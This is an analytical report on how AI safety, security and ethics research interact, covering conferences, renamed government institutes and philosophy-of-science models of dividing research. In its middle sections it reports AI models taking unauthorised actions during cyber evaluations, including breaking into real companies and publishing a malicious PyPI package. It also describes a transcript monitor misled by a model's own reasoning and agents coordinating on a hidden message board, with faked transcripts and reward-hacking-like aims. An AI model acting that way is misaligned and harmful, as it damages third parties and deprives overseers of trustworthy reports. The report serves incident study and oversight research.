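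People who moved between the fields did not make the concern about dialect a regular part of safety research. Eric Wallace, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, later led work at OpenAI on a defence against prompt injection that trains models to rank instructions by their source, so his career connects two of these four histories.

### What four cases can support

These four problems are well known and have enough papers to trace, so they are not a random sample. Successful transfers are probably easier to find this way than cases of neglect. If security researchers solved a problem in 2005 and safety researchers never realized they needed the solution, there might be no later paper connecting the two.

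Even if the four cases had been chosen at random, they would be too few to estimate reliably how often transfer succeeds. With two successes out of four, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The cases are also not independent. The lesson about adaptive testing appears in both the jailbreak and prompt injection histories, and Carlini, Rando and a few others worked on several of the papers.

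The cases can still rule out some sweeping claims. Researchers sometimes repeat work that another community has already done, as with adversarial examples. But useful methods have moved between safety and security despite the separation, and later researchers still ran weak tests after the relevant knowledge had crossed over.

Three of these problems involve an attacker, and all three eventually crossed between communities, while the only one centred on ethics did not. Attacks may cross more easily than social harms, which would fit the absence of adversarial robustness from the papers that bridge safety and ethics. But one neglected case is too few to separate this explanation from others. For example, attacks on AI systems can embarrass the companies that build them or cost them money, so companies have a reason to pay for research on attacks. Speakers of African American English who get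 worse answers may have had less influence over what those companies study.

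## Institutions that bring the communities together

Since 2023, two new conferences, two renamed government institutes and several investigations at AI companies have brought some of these communities together. The conferences include ethics, but there is little evidence so far that they have produced joint research. The clearest joint work combines safety with security, and most of it happens inside the companies.

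### SaTML

In *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Papernot (2022) announced a new conference, SaTML, that would help build a "unified, coherent scientific community" around trustworthy machine learning. Nicolas Papernot and his co-chair, Patrick McDaniel, both came from computer security and had worked on attacks against learning systems. They invited research papers, SoK surveys and short position papers with new ideas, according to a notice from the University of Washington's ECE department (UW ECE, 2022).

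SaTML first met in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023. The list of topics published by IEEE, the engineering society behind the conference, included attacks, defences and privacy, as well as fairness, accountability and transparency, the three words in FAccT's name. It did not include AI safety as a field, alignment or loss of control. The closest entry was "securely and safely integrating ML into systems". The founders were therefore mainly connecting security with machine learning, while also inviting ethics researchers to take part. AI safety researchers could still submit work on robustness or interpretability.

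The call for papers that IEEE published for the fourth conference, held in Munich in March 2026, still lists fairness as one of the conference's three main concerns, along with security and privacy. But its list of topics now puts fairness on the same line as interpretability and no longer includes accountability or transparency. Neither this list nor the earlier one is exhaustive, so researchers can still submit papers on those subjects.

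Neither call divides the subjects into separate tracks, but a conference can still accept a paper on fairness and a paper on model theft from people who never speak to each other. But some of the programme has clearly combined fields. In a competition at the 2024 conference, teams searched for backdoors that the organisers had planted in chatbots during safety training. Javier Rando, one of the organisers, later worked on the joint poisoning study.

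### IASEAI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) brings AI safety and AI ethics together. It was founded in 2024 and its president is Stuart Russell, according to Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*. Much of its known funding comes from the safety community. The Future of Life Institute gave it $1.85 million, according to the institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), and added $1.95 million in July 2026.

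The association held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in February 2025, just before a summit of governments on AI. Attendance was free but by invitation, according to Civic Tech Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* lists Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face among the participants. Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, so people from both sides of the dispute between safety and ethics attended. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and companies. Policy may be easier to agree on than research, since people can support the same rule for different reasons.

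IASEAI has also given ethics and humanitarian organisations a formal place. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and the CDAC Network, a humanitarian group, are both affiliates, and CDAC's executive director sits on the council that develops IASEAI's policies. CDAC describes IASEAI's two aims as advancing the technical foundations of "provably safe and ethical AI" and getting enforceable rules that go beyond self-regulation by companies. The first aim sounds more like Russell's research than AI ethics. An engineer may be able to prove that a system stays within a stated limit, but most disputes in ethics are about what the limit should be and who gets to set it.

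The second conference, held at UNESCO's building in Paris in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* describes a workshop that German researchers ran there to strengthen future collaboration between disciplines, which suggests the organisers still saw such collaboration as something to build.

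These accounts come mostly from members, participants and funders, who have reasons to describe the meetings favorably. They are good evidence that safety and ethics researchers attended the same meetings, but not that they then worked together. Neither the co-authorship study nor Silva and Oduro's venue study covered IASEAI. Counting how many IASEAI papers have authors from both fields would be a simple first step toward measuring collaboration.

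### The renamed government institutes

When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as priorities and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

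Those statements are hard to reconcile fully, because the institute's early evaluations had included a case study of bias in language models. For safety research, however, Kyle's assurance has mostly held up. In July 2025, five months after dropping "safety" from its name, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. Its research agenda that year also covered AI's influence on people and how well society could withstand AI's effects. The institute therefore kept studying some social questions, but its new remit left little room for studying whether AI systems treat groups unequally.

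The institute's security tests also produce evidence that safety researchers can use. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the incident as a matter for both the company's security and alignment staff.

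In March 2025 *WIRED* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US AI Safety Institute, had removed references to AI safety and AI fairness from its agreement with outside research partners. In the new agreement, NIST asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

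In September 2025 the center published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Staff measured how easily attackers could jailbreak the models or hijack agents built on them, and how often the models repeated the Chinese government's narratives. The last measure concerns bias in the sense of political slant in a foreign competitor's product. The center's new priorities left out unequal treatment, the kind of bias that AI ethics researchers usually study.

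An institute's name is therefore a poor guide to its work. The British institute kept its alignment research under a security label, while both governments explicitly moved away from fairness in public documents.

### How Claude reached real companies

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The incidents show what joint work between safety and security looks like.

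The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, explains that the prompts described a simulation without internet access. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January 2026.

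How the models reached outside systems is a security question, and a security researcher 20 years ago would have recognized most of the answer. Nobody had closed the internet connection, so the models didn't need to break out of anything. They then got in through weak passwords and pages that required no login. One used SQL injection, an old database attack. In another case, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data.

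Claude Mythos 5 carried out the most elaborate attack. It found instructions in a document for the fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. The model created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company whose scanner leaked credentials, which the model used to get further into the company's systems.

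In July, Anthropic judged that its incident was closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, took a similar view in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. He had described an earlier incident at OpenAI as more about containment than about an attacker, and he thought the lessons from Anthropic's incident were the same.

### Why the models carried on

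In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic withdrew its July explanation, which had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now found two alignment problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

In the original run, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether it could recognise evidence to the contrary, the researchers showed each result from that run individually to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for only about 1% in the original run.

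This comparison probably overstates the bias. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each result was real, whereas the original model often didn't address the question. The copies also saw each result without the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. A person who trusted that statement might reasonably have explained away some odd details too.

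In another experiment, which avoids much of this difficulty, the researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, edited the evidence it could see and let it continue several times. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs, so a mistaken belief can't fully explain what it did.

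Stronger evidence did change the model's behavior. After the researchers inserted a line stating that the machine was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders about which systems were in scope also worked, but their effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of runs when it had just read the reminder, but in only 40% three turns later.

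Anthropic also looked for causes in how it trained Mythos 5. It had left out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a job. Staff had preferred using the version without them, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy. In a later comparison, a version trained on more such tasks scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake, although it has not found a single root cause.

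### Where the two questions meet

Access and motive are separate questions, but their remedies overlap. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented these incidents, which supports the security explanation. In the British institute's incident, by contrast, staff had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so isolation could not be the safeguard and the model's behaviour mattered more.

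The two fields most clearly need each other in monitoring. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which uses another language model to read transcripts after the fact, would have caught the PyPI attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A security engineer would be unlikely to rely on a suspected intruder's explanation of the logs. But safety researchers have good reasons to read a model's reasoning, since it is often the easiest way to notice a bad intention. In another of the incidents, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not described the harm in its reasoning.

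The new rules for test prompts also draw on both fields. Anthropic now asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Security testers have long agreed in advance on which systems they may attack. With a language model, the wording also matters because the model can reason from a false claim about its environment, and the claim remains in the context after the evidence has contradicted it.

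The incidents don't fit neatly into Lin and colleagues' division between unintended harm and deliberate attacks. They were safety failures, because nobody at Anthropic wanted to harm these organisations. But the company whose credentials Mythos 5 used faced an intrusion like any other, and its security staff had to deal with it.

Some of Anthropic's employees also changed fields, at least for a while. Beginning in April 2026, before it discovered the incidents, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Most teams had finished by early summer. A single company can tell its staff to work together in this way, but a university security group and an alignment nonprofit have no common manager who could do so.

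The assessment is also Anthropic's account of its own product. The company tested its newer models in simulated versions of the incidents, and two of those models took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. In every run with such actions, the newer models had correctly written that the environment was fake, so the results may not carry over to real systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks.

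### Outside assessors at OpenAI

METR had already done similar work at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR spent six days on site. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. They were apparently trying to learn how the test would score them, behaviour that safety researchers would recognise as related to reward hacking. Because 7% of the transcripts METR examined had been faked, its investigators also had to ask whether they could trust the records, as they would after any break-in.

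Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) used the Hugging Face attack to argue for giving outside testers permanent access. These testers had often seen a model only shortly before its release, but the attack happened much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended in September that assessors inside the companies cover at least the monitoring of AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and alignment.

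OpenAI's own plans also covered both safety and security. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document in which the company asks assessors to check whether training rewards deception, whether safeguards survive jailbreaks, and how agents interact with access controls. OpenAI offers "grey box" access for testing safeguards, and safety evaluators took that term from security.

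In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request.

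Critics have mostly objected to these limits. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors.

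That choice also limits what the programme can show about the communities. All four organisations are known for AI safety or interpretability, and none is a computer security firm. Safety researchers are taking on security tasks, which is different from working with security researchers. The pilots have no results yet. If their reports combine evidence about a model's behaviour with evidence about the controls around it, they will be a better sign of shared work than the current list of subjects.

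### Ethics outside the joint work

Safety and security have drawn closer where AI agents can do damage by themselves. Once a model can break into a company, researchers who study its behaviour need to understand passwords and network access, while network administrators need to know how it behaves when a task is impossible. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* treats alignment, monitoring, security and incident response as parts of one response to the Hugging Face attack.

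Ethics has had no comparable part in this work. Both governments dropped fairness from their institutes' priorities, and the announced subjects of the embedded assessments do not include discrimination. Transluce works on child safety and manipulation, which ethics researchers also study, but its pilot is about OpenAI's alignment tests. The main exception is IASEAI, a place to meet and argue for policy.

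Some of this contrast comes from the choice of cases. An investigation into a series of break-ins naturally calls on security and safety staff, while one into a biased hiring system might bring in ethics researchers and lawyers. Even so, an ethics researcher would have had questions about the Claude incidents. When Anthropic published its July report, it had not been able to reach one of the three affected organisations. Its September assessment examines the models' reasoning at length but does not examine what the organisations lost or what the company owes them.

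## Whether separation does harm, and what to prioritise

The fact that two fields are separate doesn't mean they should be closer. If everyone who works on a problem reads the same results and follows the same leads, one misleading result can send them all in the wrong direction. Philosophers of science have built mathematical models of this danger, and in some of them researchers do better when they are kept partly apart. But this benefit appears only under narrow conditions, and AI research meets few of them. Separation can also do harm that these models leave out, when safeguards from one field undermine what another field is trying to protect.

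### Dividing scientific labour

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure. Although each chemist chose sensibly, the community should have divided its chemists between the two methods.

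Kitcher, a philosopher, worked out when a split pays. In one version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds grows with the number of people n who use it, but each extra person adds less:

P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly the method responds to more of them. If there are N researchers and the two methods cannot both succeed, the best number to put on the more promising method is

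n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, and p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building. If all 20 use X-rays, they have a 59% chance of success. Under the formula, about 12 should use X-rays and 8 should build models, which raises the chance to 79%. Splitting up no longer raises the chance of success if there are very few researchers, if extra people improve each method's chances only slowly, or if one method is far more promising.

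The chemists can divide themselves between methods without a planner. If they compete for a prize, and everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, some will leave the crowded method for one with fewer rivals. In this example, 15 would settle on one method and 5 on the other, with a 76% chance of success, so competition achieves most of what a planner could. Competition can fail when a method needs many people before it produces anything, because one person who switches gains nothing. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory whose members switch together. A community with its own funding and forums can do the same for an unpopular subject, as AI safety did while most academics considered it fringe.

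### Why less contact can help

Kitcher's chemists knew their chances in advance. In the 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman considered researchers who have to learn from experiments which option is better, and asked how many of their colleagues' results they should see.

In his example, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. They start out 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% confident that the new treatment is better. Each works on the treatment they prefer, so only the last two test the new one. It really is better, but by bad luck both get a mildly discouraging result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

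By Bayes's rule, each such result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The most confident researcher starts with odds of 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94. After both results, the odds are 1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.86, which is a probability of 46%. The other three are even less confident, so all four now work on the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new one from that work, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

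If the most confident researcher had seen only their own result, they would still have been about 56% confident and would have run another experiment. More data would probably have favoured the new treatment, and the others could have learned about it later.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. In a cycle, researchers form a ring and share results only with their two neighbours, while in a complete network everyone sees all the results. The cycle settled on the better treatment more often but took longer. Zollman also tried every possible network of three to six people. The most reliable ones mostly had just enough links to keep everyone connected, and the fastest had nearly all possible links. When only one person in a six-person group was still testing the new treatment, a complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable one to have nobody testing it in the next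 round.

The researchers still need some contact, or a group that finds the truth cannot tell the others. In the simulations in *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), random networks did worse because they had usually broken into separate pieces. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2023) models a world in which the best choice changes over time. The best networks had one large, closely connected group with weak links to several smaller communities that made different choices. Co-authorship between safety and ethics looks a little like this, since about 17% of links connect the two fields. But about two-thirds of papers never refer to the other field, and none of these models supports groups ignoring each other.

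### How narrow the effect is

In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with other values. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank when researchers collected more data per round and when groups were larger. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle reached the right answer in 100% of runs and the complete network in 99.12%, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20.

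Limited contact therefore helps mainly when a small group has little data and the options are almost equally good. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think it is better for some researchers to keep testing an option that looks unpromising, or for the whole community to demand more evidence before giving up on one. Either way, everyone can still use all the data. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) reports a compatible result from a different model, in which a mix of followers and mavericks often worked best.

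In a 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version, they concluded more cautiously that the effect of reducing contact probably matters less in real communities than people had thought. The cautious conclusion seems right, because in Zollman's model they found cases where the cycle was slower for no benefit, but none where it was less accurate.

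Historical evidence for the effect is also thin. The standard example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, using a method unsuitable for detecting the kind that causes most ulcers. In the usual account, his study stopped research on bacteria for decades. But Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed papers from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory. Radomski and colleagues suspect that other examples of harm from too much communication will be hard to find.

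In some models, more contact even helps. Rosenstock and colleagues mention one by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some participants only want to win the others over to their own view, and well-connected groups resist them better. This matters for AI because companies pay for much of the research on their own products.

### Do the models fit research on AI?

In Zollman's model, all researchers are trying to answer the same question, but safety and ethics researchers mostly ask different ones. Evidence about discrimination in hiring, for example, doesn't help establish whether people could lose control of an AI system. The model therefore gives little reason to keep the two fields apart. Kitcher briefly raises the more relevant question of how many researchers each field should have. He adds that the difficulty of retraining may keep researchers from moving where they are needed,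 but he doesn't work out what the numbers should be.

Zollman's model better fits rival solutions to one problem. With prompt injection, for example, it helped that some people knew enough computer security to restrict what a model can do while many others trained models to ignore hidden instructions. But thousands of people study attacks on language models, and a new attack or defence takes little time to try. Under those conditions, the simulations suggest that isolation would mostly slow everyone down.

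Evidence about catastrophes is much scarcer, and a few early results could easily discourage a whole field. The case for protecting unpopular approaches is stronger there, but funders could protect them by supporting people who persist with them, without researchers having to read less of each other's work.

Protection can also last too long. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that arrangements that keep a community diverse can delay agreement on a theory that works. Adaptive testing, for example, proved itself in 2018 by breaking seven of nine defences, and no community gained anything by continuing to use weaker tests after that.

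### Distinct fields, shared products

A stronger argument for keeping the fields distinct is that their standards of evidence differ. A merged field that used "robustness" to mean both coping with accidents and resisting attackers might accept the easier test for both. Threat models guard against this, and people trained in security are used to demanding them. Other skills are just as specialised, and someone who can find a flaw in an encryption scheme may not know how to interview people who have been refused a loan.

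Keeping the fields separate also protects disagreement. Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints that keep safety and ethics apart. Critics of safety research say that concern with unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from harm that marginalised people already suffer. Critics of ethics research say that it calls for things like justice without telling engineers what to change. The critics of safety research need somewhere to publish where safety researchers and their donors do not decide what counts as good work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more contact between the fields, but accept that a forced synthesis could dilute both. They also think confrontation can be useful, for instance by exposing whose evidence people treat as authoritative.

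The best argument for joining the fields is that researchers can divide up their subjects, but a company releases one chatbot with everybody's safeguards in it. People who tested detoxified models only for toxicity could not see that the models had become worse at African American English. Zhang cites a 2024 security survey by Vasisht Duddu and colleagues, who found that a defence against one threat can weaken a model's privacy or security against another. Compared with these problems, the time deep learning researchers spent rediscovering evasion attacks was a minor harm.

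Roytburg and Miller add that the split has spread to policy. They say that the *International AI Safety Report* largely neglects bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not address long-term catastrophe. The report has a section on bias, so the first criticism is too strong, but the two documents clearly have different priorities.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because ethics researchers can keep their FAccT conference and security researchers can keep their threat models while both test the same finished system. Researchers still need to decide which kinds of contact are worth the effort.

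### Shared benchmarks, joint venues and combined methods

The first of Roytburg and Miller's three recommendations is a benchmark that tests safety and fairness together, for example by requiring a model to resist jailbreaks while treating groups of users equally. They justify this by saying the fields' empirical standards are "almost entirely disjoint", but they cannot show that with co-authorship data. Silva and Oduro found a difference in methods, but most papers in both fields rely on automated scores, so the standards are closer than Roytburg and Miller suggest.

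A joint benchmark for jailbreak resistance and fairness is based on the assumption that the two affect each other and that one test can measure both. It would also have to measure usefulness, because a model that refused every request would resist all jailbreaks and treat all groups equally. The benchmark would add no information if developers could predict a model's joint result from its separate jailbreak and fairness scores.

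Roytburg and Miller also want joint conference tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. They point out that even IASEAI's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They base the proposal on the finding that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. They assume that separate venues help cause the split, but two-thirds of ethics papers already appear at general and language conferences alongside most safety research, so sharing a venue has evidently not been enough.

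Requiring co-authorship would also improve the statistic automatically, because a conference that accepts only mixed teams will publish mixed papers even if the team members never work together again. Organisers could offer places by lottery and then compare the applicants who got in with those who didn't. The venue would have failed if participants were no more likely to collaborate with or cite the other field in later years.

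If mixed review required approval from both fields, and reviewers from each independently approved 30% of submissions, only 9% would be accepted. Papers that sharply criticise either field would probably be among the first rejected. *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (Zollman, 2012) found that more contact between people who disagree can help them reach both agreement and the truth, but does not always do so. Mixed panels are reasonable as an experiment, as long as the existing conferences continue.

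The third proposal is to combine methods. Ethics researchers could use interpretability tools in their audits. To decide which values scalable oversight should enforce, safety researchers could use participatory design, in which the people a system affects help to shape it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in their survey that safety papers almost never use participatory methods, and that ethics research has not yet widely adopted the analysis of circuits inside a model.

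This assumes that the tools work outside their original setting. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a warning by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may instead detect something simpler, such as the word "not". Buolamwini and Gebru found large errors in face analysis programs by comparing results for different groups, without examining the programs' internals. Auditing models' internals would not justify the extra work if it kept finding only what such comparisons had already revealed. Participatory design would also be hard to justify if the participants' views never changed what the overseers did.

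### Five shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend connecting problems first, and leave connecting communities and philosophies to sociologists and anthropologists. They chose five areas from themes that a language model found in the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. Those papers already engage with the other field, so the list may miss good connections that nobody has made yet. It also does not treat security as a separate field.

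Conflicts between safeguards are the most promising area. The idea that technical protection works only under certain conditions appears in 63–74% of the papers, depending on how they engage with the other field. Both fields qualify or dispute this idea more often than any other theme. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose a systematic study of how safeguards interact and who suffers when they clash. Their proposal assumes that such clashes are common enough to matter and that researchers can find them before release.

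A simple experiment would compare four versions of a model: one with neither safeguard, one with each safeguard alone, and one with both. Suppose the plain model wrongly refuses 2% of requests in African American English, a jailbreak filter raises that to 4%, and a privacy method raises it to 3%. If the effects add up, the version with both should refuse 5%. A result of 12% would reveal a conflict that neither team could have found by testing its own safeguard alone. If the effects of most pairs of safeguards added up, and no group bore an unusual share of the harm, testing them separately would be good enough. The proposal deserves priority because researchers have already documented real conflicts and because the experiments don't require anyone to merge conferences or settle a philosophical dispute.

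The validity of evaluations is the most common theme, found in about three-quarters of the papers from each field. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure, and safety researchers worry that their probes detect the wrong thing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want a joint account of what an evaluation can establish, and they assume that the two fields are making the same complaint. That may be true of badly defined benchmarks, but a test for discrimination and a test for a rare catastrophe could need different evidence. There would be little reason to adopt a shared standard unless it helped researchers predict which results will hold up in actual use better than each field's existing standards do.

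Collective safety concerns what happens when many AI systems interact or fail together. Only six of the 163 papers discuss it, which could mean that researchers have neglected the problem or that safety and ethics have little to say to each other about it. Neglect seems more likely, because shared flaws matter to both fields. Suppose ten employers use unrelated hiring programs, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same program, the chance is one in ten. Safety researchers also worry about shared flaws because one attack could work on many systems at once. The proposal assumes that tests of individual systems miss such failures. The case for it would be much weaker if systems built from the same components were no more likely to fail in the same way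 than unrelated systems, and if tests of single agents predicted how groups of them behave.

The other two areas are closer to politics. Some safety research treats the release of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) mainly as a misuse risk, while some ethics research asks who controls AI and who can afford it. Limits on openness are the only theme whose coverage differs significantly with how papers engage with the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call for joint technical research on these limits, which assumes that better technical options would narrow the disagreement, but they might not. If people still disagreed just as much after accepting the same estimates of misuse and access, the dispute would be about values, which technical research could not settle.

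The last proposal is to bring public oversight into the race between AI developers. Auditing and incident reporting come up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields, but in only one of the 21 ethics papers that do. These numbers are small, and seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers also discuss oversight, so ethics researchers have not ignored it. The papers on racing mostly agree that competition weakens precautions, but disagree about whether anyone could enforce cooperation. The proposal depends on auditors having real authority. If companies under binding audits skipped as many precautions before a release as companies without them, this oversight would not be slowing the race.

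### Rewarding defence research

Zhang recommends that the AI security field give researchers more reason to work on defences. The best evidence for this is that attack papers outnumber defence papers by two or three to one at the leading security conferences. Zhang blames both reviewers, who hold defences to a higher standard, and the greater prestige of finding flaws. Discovering a flaw remains prestigious after developers have fixed it, while even a good defence can look temporary.

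The proposal assumes that more defence research would lead to more protection. Zhang considers the objection that plenty of defences already exist but companies don't use them, because they slow systems down, cost too much or require new hardware. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas and widens the proposal to include deployment, maintenance and secure hardware. Public research would still matter, because other people can't learn from a defence that one company keeps secret.

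A more serious problem is that rewarding defence papers could produce more bad defences. Many published defences have failed as soon as someone tested them properly. Zhang doesn't propose a particular incentive, but the choice probably matters a great deal. In Kitcher's model, doubling the prize for a method attracts people just as doubling its chance of success would, so a prize for publishing would attract people who can publish, whether or not their defences work. It would be better to pay for a defence only after independent attackers had spent a year trying to break it, and to pay the attackers too.

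Zhang's collection of 518 defence papers could help test the assumption. AI conferences appear to publish more defences relative to attacks than security conferences, so researchers could check how many defences from each have survived later attacks and reached real systems. If the defences from AI conferences have done no better, that would be a reason to reward researchers when their defences survive attacks and are used, instead of when they are published.
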